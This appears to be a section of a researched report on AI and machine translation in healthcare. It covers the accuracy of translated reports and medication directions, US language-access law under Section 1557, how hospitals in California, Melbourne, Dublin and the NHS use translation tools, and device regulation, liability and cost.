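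The low agreement also affects the test of automatic checks. The researchers counted a report as needing review if at least one of the eight readers rated it poor or unusable, which applied to 18 of the 30. None of the automatic methods could reliably pick these out. Their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But if 11% of ratings are poor and fall on reports at random, the chance that a report gets at least one from eight readers is

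1 − (1 − 0.112)⁸ ≈ 0.61

That gives about 18 in 30 reports, the number the researchers found. The methods may therefore have failed partly because there was little consistent judgement to predict. When the researchers required two poor ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 did better, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77, but only eight reports had two such ratings.

A more useful check might highlight the words likely to be wrong. The researchers trained a model on the radiologists' corrections to estimate which short stretches of text needed editing. It reached an AUC of 0.73 for stretches that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed. That is too low for a doctor to check only the highlighted text, and nobody has yet tested whether the highlighting saves time or catches more errors.

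Six of the eight Heidelberg readers were still in training, and none took a standard test of English. Unlike most doctors with foreign records, they could read the original German. A doctor in Chicago who could not read German would see only "multiple sclerosis". The study did not test how often such a doctor would notice the error or treat the patient differently because of it.

There seems to be more advice than evidence on handling foreign medicine lists. ECRI's *Have a game plan*, guidance for hospitals expecting World Cup visitors, recommends planning for drug names from outside the United States and calling a pharmacist when a name or strength is unclear. A good translation may not help, because the same brand name can belong to different drugs in different countries. Flomax is a prostate drug in the United States, but companies have sold an anti-inflammatory under that name in Italy.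 Translation software would normally copy the name unchanged, so the doctor needs to know the active ingredient as well.

Machine-translated reports can also be used to train other software. *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese* describes 24,283 scan reports translated with GPT-4o mini, mostly to train a program that classifies findings. Radiologists revised 150 of them for testing, which gives the test a sound basis, but mistranslations in the other reports could still train the program to use the wrong terms.

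### Original text, fixed phrases and copied numbers

The simplest safeguard is to print the original beside the translation. If "inject once daily" appears next to *Inyectar 3 veces al dia*, even a pharmacist who knows no Spanish might notice the 3. The two languages need separate lines, because when they were mixed, "once" was read as the Spanish word for eleven.

Some evidence suggests that bilingual labels help patients. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, a systematic review, found only one study of them, in which they considerably improved understanding, especially among people who didn't speak English. Patients in *Provision of Bilingual Dispensing Labels to Non-Native English Speakers* also valued them, but that study was small, relied on patients' own reports of what they understood, and included many people whose English was not limited. Neither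 result shows how many translation errors the second language helps people catch.

With fixed phrases, pharmacies don't have to translate the same direction again for every patient. A translator translates "Take 1 tablet every morning" once, someone checks the translation, and the pharmacy reuses it. California's pharmacy board offers such translations. *Accessible Label Rule References* (2023), a summary of state laws prepared for Washington's regulator, describes pharmacists cutting the phrases out of prepared sheets and attaching them to bottles. Language Scientific's *Language barriers mean millions of patients can't safely take their own medications* advertises a library of more than a million directions in 26 languages, but the library's size doesn't show that its translations are accurate.

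The wording of the phrases matters as well. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* cites a study in which patients understood translated directions better when the directions used simple terms, such as "pill" instead of "tablet". No study seems to have directly compared the error rates of fixed phrases and a current language model. Fixed phrases should prevent mistranslation of common directions, but a pharmacist can still pick the wrong phrase and produce a well-written label with the wrong dose. Fixed phrases also don't suit unusual directions, such as a steroid dose that falls every three days.

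Software can keep numbers out of the translation model by replacing each one with a marker, translating the remaining words and putting the numbers back. For a table of laboratory results, it can leave the values and units in place and translate only the test names, using a checked list. Keeping numbers out of the model is safer in principle than telling the model to preserve them, as Alarifi and colleagues did, because a model given that instruction still has to write the numbers. But no study described here compares the two methods.

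A check that every number appears in the translation would miss a swap such as "2 tablets every 6 hours" becoming "6 tablets every 2 hours", which raises the daily total from 8 tablets to 72. The software should keep each number attached to its unit, so that "2 tablets" and "6 hours" move as whole pieces. It also needs separate rules for dates and decimal marks, which can be wrong if copied unchanged.

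Copied digits may not suit every reader either. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes interviews with 511 Saudi patients about labels written in Arabic with the numbers in English. The researchers attributed misunderstandings partly to this mixture and partly to complicated directions and unclear intervals between doses. The study's design makes it hard to separate these causes, but a hospital could ask a few patients to read a dose aloud before choosing a format.

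A dose in millilitres can also be communicated correctly and still be wrong for the strength of the medicine supplied. Pharmacy Times describes a Spanish-speaking family who left hospital with a prescription for their child for 5.8 ml of phenytoin, a seizure medicine, three times a day. A nurse had marked the 5.8 ml level on a syringe with tape, which needed no translation. But the doctor had assumed a strength of 30 mg per 5 ml, which manufacturers no longer sold. At the usual American strength of 125 mg per 5 ml, filling the syringe to the tape would give the child 145 mg per dose instead of the intended 35 mg.

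## Legal duties and hospital rules for AI translation

In the United States, civil rights law sets the main limits on how hospitals use translation software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and regulators treat a failure to communicate with patients who have limited English as discrimination based on national origin. The law covers nearly every hospital, clinic and health insurer. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published in the eCFR as *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires language help to be free, accurate and timely, and to protect patients' privacy and their ability to make their own decisions.

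### Qualified interpreters and reviewed translations

When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights explaining the rule, defines this as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interprets accurately and impartially without changing, omitting or adding anything, preserves the speaker's tone, and follows professional ethics, including confidentiality. A bilingual employee's own claim to speak the language well is not enough. But the definition sets no minimum hours of training, so it could include both groups of professional interpreters in the 2012 study by Flores, although the less trained group's errors were six times as likely to have possible clinical consequences.

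The definition also covers relay interpreting, in which two interpreters work through a third language. The American Translators Association (ATA, 2022) had asked regulators to define the practice, citing the more than 250,000 speakers of Zapotec, an indigenous Mexican language, in Greater Los Angeles. Nearly all Zapotec patients need one interpreter between Zapotec and Spanish and another between Spanish and English.

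Hospitals may not rely on children or unqualified adults to interpret, except briefly in an emergency while they look for a qualified interpreter. That interpreter must then confirm what was said. An adult companion may also interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present. Raul, the twelve-year-old who interpreted "pale" as "paralyzed", should not interpret for his mother in an American emergency department today unless someone's safety is at immediate risk.

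For written text, the hospital must use a qualified translator. If it uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge sheets meet at least one of these conditions, and a sheet that lists a dose arguably meets all three. For text that meets none, the HHS letter advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

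### Live speech under the rule

The review clause was evidently written for documents. It refers to "underlying text" and "source documents or materials", and a translator can't review a sentence that a tablet has already spoken aloud. However, the rule defines machine translation as text-based automated translation, sometimes with an option for audio input or output. A chain such as LingualAI fits this definition because it translates text, even though its input and output are speech. Read literally, the definition might not cover a single model that turns speech directly into speech, which would exempt the design that leaves a reviewer the least to check.

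Experts disagree about whether the definition of machine translation covers speech-based tools. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the National Health Law Program, counts them as machine translation. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, describes the definition as covering text-based material. Haynes also writes that HHS has ruled out AI as a substitute for human interpreters in clinical, legal and consent-related conversations, citing the department's December 2024 letter, but the letter contains no such statement.

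A hospital may put a translation app in the room, but the app doesn't satisfy the duty to offer a qualified interpreter, whether or not it counts as machine translation. The definition of a qualified interpreter plainly describes a person, and software can't follow a code of ethics. Patients may decline the interpreter, however. Some of the surgical patients interviewed in Boston liked AI for its privacy, and patients like them could ask for the app instead. It is unclear how far a hospital could grant that request in a serious conversation, because the rule's list of people whom hospitals may not rely on covers adults, children and unqualified staff but not software.

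The HHS letter allows for emergencies. If an ambulance crew has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable, so the app has to keep a record of it. This requirement suggests HHS thinks the review clause can apply to a conversation, at least when it goes through text.

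Privacy law further restricts which translation tools a hospital can use. A company that handles identifiable patient data for an American hospital normally has to sign a contract accepting legal duties for that data. According to Haynes, Google doesn't sign one for the free Google Translate app, nor does Apple for its translation features. Microsoft's translation service can comply if the hospital has a contract and configures the service properly. A clinic that uses the free Google app on a nurse's phone may therefore break privacy law even if every sentence is translated accurately.

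### Changes in federal policy

American language policy has changed several times since the rule took effect in July 2024. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making English the official language. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the order applies only to federal agencies, and that even they don't have to stop offering other languages. Executive orders can't overturn statutes, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance on limited English, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026). That guidance covered organisations funded by Homeland Security, so hospitals' duties to HHS did not change.

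A federal court struck down only the gender identity provisions of the section 1557 rule in October 2025. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, which are the basis for the language duties.

The change most likely to affect patients came in July 2026. HHS removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older law that also bars discrimination by national origin. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a hospital uses the same app for every language, and the app works well in Spanish and badly in Somali. Somali patients could once have complained to HHS under Title VI about the effect alone. Now they would have to show intent. (Youdelman and de Kervor's guide, written seven months earlier, is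 out of date on this point.)

LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The section 1557 rule also depends less on proving an effect, because it imposes specific duties. An investigator can check whether the hospital offered the Somali patient an interpreter and whether a translator reviewed the discharge sheet. The rule was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, and none of these changes repealed its language provisions, so it appears to remain in force in December 2026. It is harder to predict how strictly HHS will enforce it. Youdelman told Haynes that sharp swings in federal policy have made consistent enforcement difficult.

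### Decisions in California

Haynes interviewed Californian health organisations in 2025 about how they use AI under these rules. About 70% of patients at Children's Hospital Los Angeles speak Spanish. Its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge, which limited them to about four discharges a day. Now they paste the English into Jaide Health's web platform and correct the Spanish draft, which takes 5 to 10 minutes.

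In this case study, interpreters review every draft before a family receives it, so nobody has to decide which sheets are critical. This satisfies the federal rule if the interpreters are also qualified translators. The case study never defines "critical" and "non-critical" translation, although Haynes's heading for it implies that it will.

The time saved is surprisingly large compared with Brewster's study. At the pace of the Spanish linguists in that study, translating about 545 words would take two hours, and correcting a draft of that length would take about 65 minutes. The hospital's two hours may have been a maximum that included other tasks, Jaide's drafts may be better than the ones Brewster tested, and the interpreters may be reading less carefully. More than 99% of the Spanish summaries were rated "medically acceptable", but Jaide ran that evaluation itself, using the interpreters'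 feedback.

Contra Costa Health, a county system east of San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities, who have to support more than a dozen languages, including rare ones such as Khmu, from Laos, and Mayan languages. Patients have arrived in the emergency department and in labour speaking languages that neither the staff nor the telephone service could cover. The county is testing AI drafts of written material but requires a human to check all direct communication with patients. Clinicians have some discretion in emergencies, for example to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. The policy is cautious and probably right for documents, but it can't help much with the county's worst problem, because staff can't check a translation when no one available speaks the patient's language.

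Asian Health Services in Oakland has more than 50,000 patients and works in 14 languages. It uses AI to draft forms and outreach material, which multilingual staff review, but it uses only human interpreters. Its chief executive, Julia Liou, said the tools had improved a lot within a year and described them as "not bad, but not there yet".

Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centres in northern California, decided to write its rules before adopting AI translation. It is forming a committee to vet products, define acceptable uses and settle who is liable for mistakes. It is also testing an AI scribe from Abridge and watching whether the company adds more languages. Writing the rules first makes sense, though clinicians are left translating forms and messages by hand in the meantime.

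Two other Californian organisations in the report also treat writing and speech differently. The Health Plan of San Joaquin has humans review every machine-drafted document and uses no AI interpreting. Officials at the state's health agency explained that someone can check a written translation before it goes out, whereas live interpreting leaves no time to fix errors.

The start-up No Barrier, whose product the Boston surgical patients watched, says more than 150 sites in 12 states use its spoken interpreting. Another company, Opalite, told Haynes that its customers already use its tool in clinical discussions.

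### A routine question with a serious answer

Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer interviewed by Haynes, said that federal rules clearly require a human in the loop but don't define a "critical" conversation. Haynes offers a hypothetical three-level scheme. Consent for surgery, mental health visits and a new cancer diagnosis would always need a human interpreter. Software alone could handle appointment reminders and directions to radiology. At the middle level, which includes routine follow-up visits ("How are you feeling? Any new issues?"), AI could support a conversation if the clinician had ready access to an interpreter.

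Suppose a nurse puts that question through an app to a Spanish-speaking woman who has come for a blood pressure check. She answers, *El martes se me durmió el brazo*. The app translates this as "On Tuesday my arm fell asleep", which is correct word for word. The English suggests that she lay on her arm, but the Spanish is also an ordinary way of describing numbness, and sudden numbness in one arm can be a warning of a stroke. An interpreter might ask how long it lasted or tell the nurse that the phrase was ambiguous. The nurse has no reason to call an interpreter, because the translation reads as a harmless remark.

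LingualAI's proposed triggers for calling an interpreter have the same weakness. Opalite's system automatically flags medium- and high-risk content for human review, but it could miss this remark too if it assesses risk from its own translation.

The lowest level has a similar weakness. Haynes would let AI alone handle "portal messages about nonurgent issues", but a clinic can't know that a message in Vietnamese is non-urgent until someone has understood it. Even someone calling to book an appointment may explain why they want one.

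A safer rule would separate what the hospital sends from what the patient reports. A translator can approve a reminder or a set of directions once, and the hospital can reuse it thousands of times. An open question about symptoms can't be classed as non-critical, because nobody knows the answer in advance. A nurse who has to use an app can follow the open question with specific ones, such as whether the patient has had any numbness, weakness or trouble speaking since the last visit. This wouldn't catch everything, but it would give the woman a second chance to report the problem with her arm in words that are harder to misunderstand.

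### Melbourne, Dublin and the NHS

The ten-language trial at Monash Health in Melbourne covers real consultations and inpatient care. Lagonsin reports that the hospitals will keep professional interpreters, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations. Monash therefore has to decide when staff can use the app and when they need an interpreter, much as the Californian providers do, but on a larger scale, since it provides 4.5 million episodes of care a year. The June 2026 announcement included no results. The most useful results would be how often staff started with the app and then had to call an interpreter, and how often they should have called one but did not.

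St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, or about 26 times a day. Most bookings were for on-site visits of less than an hour (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up 70% of the bookings. These are widely spoken languages with plenty of training text, so translation software should do better in them than in Somali or Khmu.

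The hospital asked companies for quotations by 22 July 2026. It wants a tool for staff who urgently need to make themselves understood, and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical histories. The first use resembles the emergency exception in the American letter. The second is riskier, because a translation that drops a "no" from a medical history can harm the patient. The hospital listed translation quality in a medical context, ease of use and compliance with European privacy law as essential requirements, and said it would choose on cost and functionality. It could also ask each bidder for error rates in the five main languages, with separate figures for staff's questions and patients' answers.

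In Britain, some NHS hospitals use CardMedic, which the anaesthetist Rachael Grimaldi founded in 2020. It gives staff digital flashcards for common clinical conversations, translated in advance, which the patient can read or hear. Pharmacies use the same fixed-phrase approach for labels, but in conversation the cards can't cover everything a patient might say in reply. NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting in primary care advised against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody could assure their quality. The guidance predates today's language models, but most of these products still lack quality assurance.

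### When software counts as a medical device

If a translation tool counted as a medical device, its maker would have to meet safety requirements before selling it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, whether it counts depends mainly on whether the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Google Translate is not intended for such a purpose, and it does not become a medical device when a doctor uses it to ask about chest pain.

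American law also excludes some administrative and record-keeping software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will usually not review a scribe that only drafts a note for the doctor to approve, but it may review one that suggests a diagnosis. These rules could change. AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association sent the agency its advice on "potential regulatory frameworks" on 19 October.

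In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and an outside body usually has to assess it. Software that only stores or transmits information is not a medical device. Translation software fits neither description well, because it is meant to pass on what the patient said but produces new text, on which the doctor bases a diagnosis.

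In guidance on AI scribes published in April 2025, NHS England said that a product that only produces a transcript is unlikely to be a medical device if qualified users can easily verify the text. It said a product that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is one. The case for exempting simple transcription from device regulation is much weaker when the doctor can't read the patient's language and so can't easily check the transcript.

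Classing a translation product as a medical device would not show that it is safe to use. In Britain, the makers of most devices in the lowest-risk class themselves declare that their products meet the requirements. A hospital would still need to ask for test results in the languages its patients speak.

### Who answers for an error

The section 1557 rule places its duties on the hospital or clinic, not on the software company. HHS can investigate a provider that fails to meet them, and patients can sue in some circumstances. Patients may also sue for malpractice. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a review of 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant role. The cases cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the provider had not used a competent interpreter, and in 12, relatives or friends had interpreted,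 including two children. These cases predate current AI tools, but a hospital that used an unreviewed app when an interpreter was available would face a similar argument.

A clinician at Aliados said, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." This rule is workable for a note in English but strange for a discharge sheet in Somali that the doctor can't read. In practice, the translator who reviewed the sheet is best placed to take responsibility for it, which is another reason to have a translator review it.

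The software company's share of liability depends largely on its contract with the hospital and on national law. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult without a record of its output. In Rabotin's script about Tylenol, the patient heard a dangerous dose but the note showed the correct one, so the note would have supported the doctor.

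### Safety, delay and cost

Interpreters' organisations object to AI interpreting on grounds of safety and accountability. An interpreter can ask what an idiom means, admit to not knowing a word and correct a mistake, and a hospital can find out afterwards who interpreted. In 2024, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, an American group drawn largely from the interpreting field, published principles for AI interpreting that include accountability for errors and harm, openness about quality, and the user's right to choose. Interpreters' livelihoods are also at stake, but good evidence supports their objection. Trained interpreters made far fewer serious errors than Google Translate and other apps in the tests described earlier.

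Hospitals reply that interpreters are often unavailable. Contra Costa's staff described dropped calls, outdated equipment and nights when coverage ran short. Cost is also an obstacle. Haynes was told that interpreting by telephone typically costs $2 to $5 a minute, or $20 to $50 for ten minutes, compared with the $6.90 to $10.60 assumed in the LingualAI study. A discharge sheet of the median length in Seattle would cost about $24 to $73 to translate into one language at the quoted rate of $0.10 to $0.30 a word. Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse providers for language services, and only 18 states have arranged for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) to do so in its ordinary fee-for-service programme.

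A hospital that compares interpreters with an app only on price per minute will overstate what it saves by switching to the app, because it leaves out what happens after the visit. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters during hospital stays was associated with fewer readmissions. The estimated saving for the hospital was $161,404 a month after paying for the interpreters. The estimate may not apply to other hospitals, and insurers may keep much of the benefit when a readmission is avoided.

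Both sides are right about different patients. If a woman in labour speaks Khmu and the telephone service has no interpreter, an imperfect translation may be the best help available, provided the software supports Khmu and someone checks the record later. A Spanish speaker whose hospital can reach a trained interpreter within a minute or two gains little from the app and is exposed to its errors. Jeffrey Miller of the Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that if cost and speed became the focus, "quality will not have enough of a voice".
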